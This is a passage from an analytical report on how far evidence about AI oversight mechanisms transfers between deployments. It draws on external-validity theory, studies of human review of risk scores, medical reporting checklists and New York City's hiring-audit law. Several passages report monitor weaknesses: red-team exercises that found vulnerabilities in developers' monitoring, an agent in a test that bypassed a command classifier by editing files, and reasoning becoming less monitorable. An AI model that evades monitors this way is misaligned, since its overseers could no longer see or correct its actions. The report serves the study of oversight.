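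Testers have already found gaps of this kind. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one against part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and one against OpenAI's monitoring. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. Each result is a reason to treat the developer's count of incidents as a minimum, though neither shows that a model has exploited such a gap.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide the problem into separate claims for an outside evaluator to test. The first two are that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, and that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. If the red-teamers stage all their episodes in monitored systems, they test only the second claim, and the estimate of 20 incidents leaves out whatever happens where no monitor is running.

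## Carrying a finding to another deployment

A company that copies an oversight mechanism has to predict how it will work with different staff, a different agent and different tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report comparing auto mode with human approval and noted that the data came only from Claude Code. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. An agent in another app may handle documents or messages instead of code, and its user may not be a programmer, so the classifier's 89% block rate on dangerous commands might not hold there.

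Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, separate two inferences that people often confuse. Generalizability is whether a finding holds in the population the sample came from, such as all Claude Code sessions, while transportability is whether it holds in a different population, such as sessions in another app or at a bank. Transportability is usually harder to establish, but most readers of a deployment report need it because their own organisation was not part of the population studied.

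### How deployments differ

Findley and colleagues list six dimensions on which a study can differ from the place where someone wants to use its result. They use "mechanisms" to mean the causal route to an effect, which is a narrower sense than the one in "oversight mechanism".

| Dimension | Approval step | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Reviewers spot bad actions, or developers give the agent safer tasks to avoid prompts | The monitor stops bad actions, or staff take more care because they know about it |
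| Settings | A test environment or a live system | An internal tool or a public product |
| Treatments | Approving every command, or approving one plan | Blocking an action, or raising an alert afterwards |
| Outcomes | Commands refused, or customers harmed | Alerts raised, or losses avoided |
| Units | Paid testers, or bank employees | Coding sessions, or customer conversations |
| Time | Before or after a change of model | Before or after attackers learn how the monitor works |

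Two oversight mechanisms with the same name can be different interventions. Reviewing a plan and answering a permission request both count as human approval, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap doesn't prove that users notice danger more often in plans, since they may reject a plan because they want a different design. Even so, a result about one kind of approval can't substitute for a result about the other.

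Differences in units and settings can matter just as much. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, and players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's paid testers, who didn't know what the company was measuring, missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. People who choose to play a game about computer security may also know more about the subject. Either figure could be accurate for its own setting but far from the miss rate at a bank.

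Findley and colleagues warn that a result may hold when either of two dimensions changes but not when both change at once. For example, an approval step might keep working when a company changes only its agent or only its reviewers, but fail when new reviewers have to judge a new agent's unfamiliar commands.

They describe the total error with a formula, which in simplified notation is

measured effect = effect in the target population + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + *b*₄

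The first two biases concern internal validity. *b*₁ arises if the groups in the comparison already differed, and *b*₂ if the treatment works differently in the two groups. The other two concern external validity. *b*₃ arises if the units in the study respond differently from those outside it, and *b*₄ if the study's treatment or outcome isn't the one the reader cares about.

Suppose a software company has ten teams and tries an approval step in two of them, where it prevents six failures per team each month. The other eight teams do simpler work, and the step would prevent one failure per team each month. The average effect across all ten teams is (2 × 6 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 2. The bias *b*₃ is the share of teams left out multiplied by the difference in effects, 0.8 × (6 − 1) = 4. Even a flawless trial in the two teams would overestimate the company-wide effect, giving six failures prevented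 per team each month instead of two.

Findley and colleagues conclude that external bias can do as much harm as internal bias. This is true for someone deciding whether to adopt a mechanism, because the total error affects them whatever its source. It still makes sense to work on internal validity first, the priority Campbell and Stanley set, because there is no finding to apply elsewhere until somebody has established an effect in the original case.

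### Generalising to a theory

Robert Yin, whose handbook *Case Study Research* first appeared in 1984, argues that a case is more like an experiment than like one person in a survey. Researchers use a single experiment to test a theory, not to estimate a rate, and then use the theory to predict what will happen elsewhere. Yin calls this analytic generalisation. Further cases can strengthen the theory by producing the same result where the theory predicts it, and a different result where the theory predicts a difference.

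Anthropic's testers may have performed poorly because people stop reading prompts when nearly all of them are harmless. If so, catch rates should be higher where bad actions are common, and the evidence roughly fits. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 14% of them. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, and people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. In Wauters's game, a third of commands were threats, and players caught about two-thirds of the threats.

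But the players also knew what to look for, so a theory that people catch only what they are looking for would explain their result equally well. Choosing between the two theories requires a case where they predict different results, such as reviewers who know exactly what to look for but rarely see it. Airport security officers are in that position, which is one reason for projecting false weapons onto their screens.

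With analytic generalisation, it is also easier to predict the direction of an effect than its size. A bank that accepts the first theory has a reason to cut the number of harmless prompts, but it doesn't know how many more bad refunds its staff would catch. The right remedy also depends on the theory. If reviewers miss danger because they have stopped reading, the bank should send them fewer prompts, but if they read the prompts without understanding them, it should train them.

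### Leaving the judgement to the reader

In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba argue that case study researchers can't say where else their findings apply, because they know only the setting they studied. Anyone who wants to use the findings elsewhere has to judge how similar the two settings are. Lincoln and Guba call this transferability, and they ask researchers to describe the original setting in enough detail to make that judgement possible.

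This division of work is sensible because Anthropic can't know how busy a particular bank's staff are, but it can publish how many prompts its testers saw, how long they took over each and what the dangerous commands were. The kind of record an organisation keeps also matters. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in random order, logs each time a clinician overrules it and monitors for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. They argue that only the first hospital can confidently defend its decision to use the model. A third hospital could also learn much more from the first, including which kinds of patient lead clinicians to overrule the model, even if it more closely resembled the second.

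Transferability provides no rule for deciding which similarities matter. Two companies might use the same agent in the same industry and still differ in the one respect that made the approval step work. A reader who judges by overall resemblance will miss that difference. The planners of a well-known nutrition project made the same mistake.

### Support factors

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie describe a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and gave extra food to young children. Evaluators credited it with reducing malnutrition, but a project that Bangladesh adopted on the same model had little effect. In many households there, men did the shopping and a mother-in-law decided how the family shared its food, so teaching mothers did little to change what the children ate. Some families also gave children the extra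 food in place of their usual meals.

A support factor is a condition that must be present for a mechanism to produce its effect. In Tamil Nadu, one support factor was the mothers' control over food. Few people would think to list it while studying only Tamil Nadu, because it was present in every village and so explained none of the differences between them.

An approval step has support factors of the same kind. At a software company, it may depend on engineers who understand the code, have time to read it and can delay a release without trouble from their managers. It also requires the agent to wait for an answer. If a bank gives its staff the same screen but sets a target of 60 approvals an hour, it has copied the step without the time to read that supports it. A missing support factor can remove the whole effect, as it largely did in Bangladesh.

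Cartwright and Hardie also ask how generally to describe the cause. Teaching mothers about nutrition worked in one place but not in the other, while teaching whoever decides what the child eats might have worked in both. Similarly, "an engineer approves each change" is probably too specific to apply to a bank. A better description is that each action is reviewed before it takes effect by someone who understands it and is free to refuse it.

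A finding can be stated too generally. "Someone who is able to catch errors checks the work" would hold almost everywhere, but only because the ability to catch errors is part of the description. A useful version specifies conditions that a company can check before it adopts the step, such as the time available for each decision.

The main objection to support factors is that nobody can list them all. It helps to imagine that the step has failed at the new company and ask why, and to look for reports of failure elsewhere. The Bangladeshi project's failure revealed more about the support factors than another success in Tamil Nadu would have.

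### Comparing the steps

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel suggests comparing the process in the two places one step at a time, a method he calls comparative process tracing. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers compared how the three species process the poison, concentrating on the stages where rats and mice differ. Humans turned out to be closer to rats.

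An approval step might have three stages: a dangerous action triggers a prompt, the reviewer opens the details, and the reviewer recognises the danger and refuses. If the rates for these stages at the original company are 90%, 80% and 90%, it stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 65% of dangerous actions. A second company finds from its own log that reviewers open the details only 30% of the time. If the other two rates carry over, it should expect to stop about 24%.

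Steel points out that such reasoning can become circular. Someone who needs to know that two places are alike in every relevant way has to study the new place so thoroughly that the original study becomes unnecessary. He answers that researchers need to compare only the stages likely to differ, and that they can sometimes compare a late stage instead of earlier ones, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there. In the example, the second company measured one stage. It still needs a reason to believe that its reviewers recognise danger as often as the original reviewers did, and that assumption is the most likely to be wrong if the work is different.

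A company that already has the agent running can often avoid extrapolating from another company's report by running a seeded test of its own reviewers. The result would be stronger evidence than any extrapolation, though the report would still help the company choose which commands to plant. A company that hasn't yet bought the agent can't run this test and has to rely on other people's evidence.

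### Reweighting a catch rate

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out mathematically when a result can move from one population to another. In the simplest case, the two places differ only in their mix of cases, and the formula is

P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P′(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, such as a refusal, and do(*x*) means somebody put the mechanism in place. *z* is the type of case, and the prime marks the new deployment. The formula multiplies the success rate for each type of case in the original study by that type's share in the new deployment, then adds the results.

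Anthropic's tester study provides suitable figures, with a catch rate of about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. For simplicity, treat every command as either early or late:

| Share of dangerous commands that come late | Calculation | Expected catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 5% | 14.6% |
| 80% | 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 5% | 7.4% |

The same reviewers would therefore catch half as many dangerous commands at a company with long sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so this adjustment leaves its 89% unchanged. The classifier's lead over the reviewers would be about 74 percentage points in the first row and 82 in the second.

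The calculation is easy, but it needs several assumptions. The most important is that reviewers at the new company catch the same share of commands as the testers did at the same stage of a session. That share depends on the reviewers' skill, what they stand to lose and how obvious the commands are.

The weights must also be shares of dangerous commands, which are hard to count, rather than shares of all prompts. If agents go wrong more often in long tasks, 70% of a company's dangerous commands may come late even though only 40% of its prompts do. The expected catch rate would then be 8.6% instead of 12.2%.

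The two groups also have to be narrow enough that the reviewers in each are similarly attentive. A reviewer who has answered 400 prompts belongs in the "50 or more" group but may be less attentive than one who has answered 60. Anthropic also doesn't give a rate for the middle of a session. If there were only two groups, the overall rate of 13.6% would mean that about 28% of the testers saw the command late, but some of them probably saw it mid-session.

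Finally, answering prompts must itself cause the decline. If the decline arose only because fast clickers were the ones who reached a fiftieth prompt, careful staff who work long sessions might still catch 17% or more, and the 7.4% estimate would be wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that the correct formula depends on the causal relationships, and that adjusting for a variable that merely accompanies the real cause can make an estimate worse.

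Reweighting can't make up for a missing support factor either. If a bank's payments go out before anyone answers the prompt, the catch rate is zero both early and late, so it stays zero under any weights.

### Do people correct algorithmic errors?

The Allegheny studies found that child welfare staff didn't simply copy wrong risk scores. Studies of other places that use risk scores give mixed support to the broader claim that people correct algorithmic errors, an assumption behind many oversight rules.

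Judges use scores unevenly. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied courts in Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing some people for nonviolent crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. They may have agreed that these defendants were likely to reoffend but thought them less to blame. If so, they were pursuing another aim rather than correcting the tool's mistake.

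A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Human discretion led to less equal treatment in Kentucky, whereas in Allegheny the gap between Black and white children was smaller when staff made the decisions than it would have been with the tool alone.

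The best evidence for the claim comes from a randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which studied teams of about five social workers in Colorado who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 children in the trial, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change. Teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who weren't, but they didn't follow the score mechanically. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to things the tool didn't measure, such as a recent change in the family.

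This is strong evidence that people decide better with such a tool than without it. To test whether people correct the tool's errors, a trial would have to compare people using the tool with the tool deciding alone. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done and concluded that the teams probably did better. That conclusion is less secure than the 21% figure because it depends on a model of decisions nobody made.

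In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there received a score along with the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. In the Colorado trial, investigations and services for high-scoring children hadn't increased. Outcomes improved in both places, but apparently by different means. A county that adopts a similar tool therefore has good reason to hope for a benefit but little basis for predicting how its staff will produce it. The outcomes also differ, because later reports depend on somebody contacting the authorities and hospital admissions don't.

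Neither trial recorded what people said when they disagreed with a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. A lottery had assigned some of these referrals to teams with access to a score. These teams discussed each referral and reached a view before looking at the score. They changed their decision because of a high score only twice.

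Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong, arguing for example that it gave too much weight to the past or couldn't account for a recent divorce. Some of these arguments were sound, because the tool didn't use the current report, but others were mistaken. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool had no criminal justice data.

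Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the caseworkers' view. This is a serious problem for the claim that people correct errors, because an error shared by the caseworkers and the tool would have gone unquestioned. The caseworkers rarely let the tool change their minds, which protected their decisions from its mistakes but also made it less likely to correct theirs.

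Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their sample is too small to rule out a large one in either direction. A calculation from their figures shows that the odds of investigation could be anywhere from 63% lower to 79% higher for a score ten points higher. They add that the data come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and that both the tool and the meetings have since changed. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

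Douglas County and the Colorado trial are useful to compare because they had much in common, including group discussion and a 20-point score. Caseworkers in Douglas County were supposed to look at the score only after reaching a view. In the trial, teams could see the score while deciding, and it seems to have changed what they talked about. That might explain the trial's larger effect, though a trial with more than 4,000 children could also detect a benefit from changing only a few decisions.

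Together these studies support the narrower claim that people who have relevant information a tool lacks can sometimes make better decisions than the tool would alone. Grimon and Mills suggest that such information, along with group discussion, may have been essential to their result. Someone approving a coding agent's command often lacks such information, because much of what they know about the task comes from the agent. Good results in child welfare are therefore weak evidence that reviewers will catch an agent's mistakes when prompted for approval. They are more relevant to a bank employee who can open the customer's file before approving a refund.

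### When the overseen model changes

Even the company that wrote a report may be unable to rely on it a year later. The political scientist Kevin Munger, who studies what he calls temporal validity, argues that anyone who ignores time is assuming that effects and the population stay the same, and that researchers can already identify and measure everything that might distort the result. Findley and colleagues, who summarise his argument, call these assumptions untenable. They also observe that every practical use of a finding concerns the future, so no study's sample includes the population the finding will be applied to.

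These assumptions are less likely to hold for AI oversight than for most subjects, because a company may replace its agent several times in a year and may also change the monitor. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research attack the classifier, strengthened it in response, and let Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So an update that helps overall can still create new gaps, and an error rate is only reliable for the version tested.

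Attackers also adapt. In another evaluation for the same report, none of an outside firm's 720 attack attempts succeeded against newer Claude models running auto mode. But the firm had developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a real attacker would develop them against the model in use.

Changes in an agent can weaken a monitor even if the monitor itself stays the same. Many monitors read the text in which an agent reasons before it acts. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that it could erode. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues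 reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in tests of new models, many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's research supports the same conclusion. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better base models are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some later training can increase models' control over it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

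The reweighting formula shows how much this could change an old result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions when the agent writes out its plan and 40% when it doesn't. If the agent writes out its plan before 90% of its harmful actions, the monitor catches 85% of them. If a new model writes out its plan before only half of its harmful actions, the catch rate falls to 65%, even though the monitor is the same. The fall could be larger, because the new model might also write plans that are harder to interpret.

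One reply is that some findings depend on things that change slowly. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, treat causal mechanisms as the part of a social phenomenon that can carry across contexts, places and times. By that reasoning, a report will stay relevant longer if the oversight it describes works through a mechanism that doesn't depend on a particular model. A network rule that blocks all uploads to outside sites doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning. People will probably still stop reading repetitive prompts after the next model release.

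The reply is persuasive for the part of the process that stays the same. But a network rule can stop only the traffic that passes through it, and a more capable agent may find another route, as the agent in Ji and colleagues' test did when it bypassed the classifier by editing files. The rule's catch rate can remain at 100% while its coverage of dangerous actions falls. Similarly, human reviewers may be as attentive as ever and still fail to follow what a newer agent is doing.

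A company can reduce the problem by repeating its cheaper measurements. The manuscript *Knowledge Decays* argues that researchers can keep quantitative description up to date at a much lower cost than causal findings. A company that ran a careful trial of its monitor may not be able to afford another for every new model, but it can rerun a set of planted cases each time and compare the catch rates. It will also need to add new cases, since the old ones represent the mistakes of earlier agents.

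## A standard for reading deployment reports

Other organisations can use a company's measurements only if the company publishes enough detail to interpret them. Medical researchers faced this problem earlier with reports on one patient, one hospital or one new treatment, and wrote checklists of what such reports should contain. Four of these checklists cover much of what a deployment report needs.

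### What the medical checklists require

The closest model is SQUIRE 2.0, which covers projects to improve the quality or safety of health care, such as a hospital's new procedure for checking drug doses. EQUATOR Network's *The SQUIRE reporting checklist* has 18 items. It requires authors to explain why they expected the change to work, describe the setting, and state how they tested whether the change caused the results. They must also report missing data, unintended harms, costs, and the funder's role in designing the project and writing it up. A software company using SQUIRE to describe an approval step would probably mention that its engineers were free to delay a release, which a bank considering the same step needs to know.

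SQUIRE has no items specific to AI. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small, early studies in which an AI system's advice affects real patients. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, and 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop it. Authors must identify the version of the AI system, date every change to it during the study, and report any change in outcomes that followed. They must also say how far clinicians agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds. Vasey and colleagues count the clinicians as study participants because their experience can affect the results. For the same reason, a report on AI oversight should describe the reviewers as well as the system they review.

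Published descriptions of treatments often lack the detail needed to replicate them. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 137 non-drug treatments, of which only 39% were adequately described in the main paper or the material it referred to. Asking the authors for more information raised this to 59%. The paper's checklist, TIDieR, has 12 items, including the materials, the procedure, who carried it out, how often, and any changes during the study. One item covers how the researchers checked that staff followed the plan, and another covers how far staff did follow it. A deployment report that included both would reveal when engineers were supposed to read every change but mostly approved changes without reading them.

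Authors who follow TIDieR also describe what the comparison group received in more detail than "usual care." "Manual approval" is just as vague in a report on AI oversight, since it could mean five prompts a day or 500.

The CARE checklist is for reports on a single patient, so it suits an account of one prevented incident. According to *The CARE guidelines* (2013), case reports written without reporting standards aren't rigorous enough to guide medical practice. The 13 items in *The CARE guidelines checklist* include a timeline, the other diagnoses the doctor considered, any harmful or unexpected events, the reasoning about cause and effect, and the patient's own view where possible. For the file Claude tried to publish, the "other diagnoses" would be the network filter and anything else that might have kept the file private. The employee whose work the classifier interrupted could supply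 the patient's view.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much checklists help. Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials, has improved reporting. Hoffmann and colleagues found that descriptions of treatments were still deficient years after many journals had endorsed it. Both could be right if authors report more than they used to but still too little. Vasey and colleagues also warn that following their checklist isn't a sign of good methods. For example, a company could complete every item and still have compared its worst month with an ordinary one.

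Even a company that followed all four checklists could omit facts that matter for oversight. DECIDE-AI covers the version of one AI system, but in an oversight report the AI system and the mechanism that checks it can change separately. None of the checklists specifically requires authors to report coverage. DECIDE-AI requires authors to explain how they identified errors but not to plant any, so a reader may learn how many errors staff found without learning how many staff missed. SQUIRE and DECIDE-AI both include the funder's role, which is close to the question of who could redact, delay or veto the report, but a company could describe that role fully without mentioning a veto.

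### Proof drills

A newer proposal concerns the records of individual decisions. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, describes exercises in which staff from several departments use their records to reconstruct one recent case whose outcome an AI system influenced. They must finish within a time limit that depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

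His example is a firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints, some of them about safety. An investigator asks why one complaint received a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a chart of who is responsible for AI governance, but it has no record connecting the complaint to the AI's output, any human review and the final decision.

A complete case file would contain:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the AI's output, the action that followed and any human edits
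- the system in force at the time, including the model, its instructions, the main settings and the approvals for major changes
- the sources of the information that shaped the outcome, in a form that a reviewer can verify
- the person responsible, the checks that took place, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons for any later changes

Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap in the organisation's controls, which it should fix before trying again, rather than as proof of wrongdoing. This seems right, because a firm with poor records may have made a good decision. A proof drill tests only whether an outsider could check the firm's claims. Passing one doesn't show that the oversight mechanism works, since a firm with perfect records may still have made a bad decision.

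The result also depends on who picks the case. A firm will probably pick one with good records, so an outsider should choose at random. The outsider should choose from a list of outcomes, such as all the refunds a bank paid, rather than from the mechanism's log, because a refund that skipped the approval step wouldn't appear in the approval log.

One successful drill shows little about whether a firm could reconstruct other cases. If the firm reconstructs ten out of ten randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that it could reconstruct at least 74% of all its cases. After one success in one attempt, that lower limit is only 5%.

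### Eight questions

The questions below draw on the medical checklists, the proof drills, and the problems with counting, causation, selection and transfer that affect single deployments. They are this report's own proposal, and no journal, regulator or standards body has adopted or tested them.

| Question | Answer that suffices | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What happened, where, when and with which versions? | A claim in the past tense, with dates and the versions of both the AI system and the oversight mechanism | Write the narrowest claim the evidence supports, and judge that |
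| 2. How much did the mechanism see? | Its coverage of all activity and of dangerous actions, with every exemption listed | Apply the results only to activity it is known to have seen |
| 3. What share of bad cases did it catch? | A seeded test, with the number, kind and origin of the planted cases | Don't treat a low incident count as evidence of safety |
| 4. Can an outsider follow a case through the records? | Several cases that an outsider chose, reconstructed from records made at the time | Treat the counts as the organisation's word |
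| 5. What would have happened without it? | A comparison that deals with the most likely rival explanation | Drop words such as "reduced" and "prevented" |
| 6. What did it cost? | Mistaken blocks, delays, workarounds and any harm | Don't conclude that it is worth adopting |
| 7. Who chose this case, and who could change the account? | The number of deployments that tried the mechanism, the reason for reporting this one, and anyone who could redact, delay or veto | Assume it may be one success among many failures |
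| 8. Where else should it work? | The conditions it depends on, in terms another organisation can check | Keep the finding to this deployment and these versions |

The order matters because a sound method for identifying causes can't correct a bad count. If a company randomly assigns a monitor to half its teams but measures success by the number of incidents staff report, the trial could mostly measure how willing each team is to report them.

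A missing answer limits what readers can conclude from a report, but it doesn't make the rest of the report worthless. For example, a hospital with no comparison group can still establish that its reviewers caught 31 of 40 planted errors, but not that the reviewers made patients safer.

Readers should also ask the organisation before treating an answer as missing, because Hoffmann and colleagues' figures suggest that many authors have the details but didn't print them. If the organisation declines to answer, its reason matters. Withholding the exact commands in a seeded test may keep attackers from learning them, but that doesn't explain withholding the number of commands.

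### What each level of evidence permits

The answers determine how strong a sentence the reader can write about the mechanism. In this table, the examples concern an imaginary bank where employees approve a chatbot's refunds:

| Evidence | Strongest sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One verified instance in real use | This can be done | An employee can review a chatbot's refund before the bank pays it |
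| Complete records for a stated period | This happened here | Employees rejected 212 of 9,000 refunds in March |
| A seeded test | It caught this share of cases like these | Employees caught 31 of 40 planted bad refunds |
| One event, with the main rival explanations tested | It probably prevented this harm | The rejection on 9 March probably saved the bank $4,000 |
| A fair comparison inside the deployment | It changed this outcome here by about this much | Approval prevented 30 to 50 wrong refunds a month, compared with branches that a lottery left without it |
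| Results from several deployments that match a prediction about when the mechanism succeeds and fails | This works under conditions C | Approval prevents wrong refunds where staff can open the customer's file and have a minute for each decision |

A design document alone doesn't support any of these sentences. Companies don't have to work through the rows in order. The bank could run a good randomised comparison without a seeded test, although it would then know less about why the step worked.

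The last sentence requires at least one deployment where a condition was absent and the mechanism did worse, as the prediction implied.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test case for these questions because people make claims of every kind about it, and the evidence comes from outsiders. The *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

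The audit required by Local Law 144 is an oversight mechanism for hiring software. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects or favours applicants of each sex and race, and the employer must post the results on its website. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

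The city's enforcement is a second layer of oversight, which checks the employers. Evidence about one layer is easily mistaken for evidence about the other, so the first step is to separate the claims. "Employers post audits" and "employers comply" are claims about the second layer. "The tools are fair" is about the software, and "the law reduces discrimination" is a causal claim about the whole arrangement.

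### What a missing audit means

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of whether employers post their audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers drew the sample of 391 employers at random from a list mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can infer little from it about, for example, restaurants.

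| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not listing jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The law covers an employer only if its software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, so we can't conclude that 95% of employers broke it. Under the city's rules, an employer meets this definition if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the definition, and nobody outside can see how much weight it gives the score.

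A missing audit therefore has several possible explanations. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit but be withholding it, or have posted it somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law.

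The share of covered employers that complied with the posting rule could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It would be 5% if all 391 employers were covered, and 100% if only the 18 that posted audits were. Even this range assumes that all 18 were required to post, but one of them argued in a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The same reasoning applies to a single employer. Suppose, with **invented probabilities**, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an employer is illegally failing to post an audit, a 60% chance that the law doesn't cover it, and a 10% chance that it has posted one. A search would find nothing in 100%, 98% and 15% of these cases respectively. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a violation is

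0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.15) = 33%.

The search has raised it by only three percentage points, because employers outside the law rarely post audits either.

Wright and colleagues also emailed employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. This makes it more plausible that the law didn't cover many employers in the sample, but nobody checked the answers, and an employer that knew it was in violation had good reason not to reply. The emails also turned up two audits that the students' search had missed. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) later gathered 116 public audits dating up to November 2024 and also found them hard to locate. Their larger number doesn't show that compliance rose, since they collected every audit they could find instead of checking a fixed sample of employers.

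### What few complaints mean

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise the results in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* and describe the number of complaints as extremely low. The city agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

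Before complaining to the agency, an applicant has to learn that software assessed the application, suspect that the employer broke this particular law, and decide that reporting it is worth the effort. An employer that breaks the law by not telling applicants about the software is therefore especially unlikely to attract a complaint.

The Comptroller's auditors tested the last part of this process by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, 75% of the test calls never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. This was a seeded test of the complaint system, and a better one than most companies run on their own monitors. But readers need the number of calls to interpret the percentage. The true rate of lost calls could be anywhere from 19% to 99% if the auditors made four calls, or from 65%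 to 83% if they made 100.

Suppose applicants call the hotline about one violation in 50 (an invented figure) and one call in four reaches the agency. The complaint system then detects 0.5% of violations. If there were 200 violations, the agency would still have a 37% chance of receiving no complaints. By the rule of three, adjusted for the detection rate, receiving no complaints would be consistent with up to about 600 violations.

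The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Because both reviews covered the same companies, this is strong evidence that the agency's was too lenient or too shallow. It doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, since one company can have several violations and the agency hadn't fully investigated the potential ones.

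Researchers and campaigners had identified all 32 companies because the companies had published audits, so the review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. It provides no estimate for employers that had posted nothing, and most of the uncertainty is about them.

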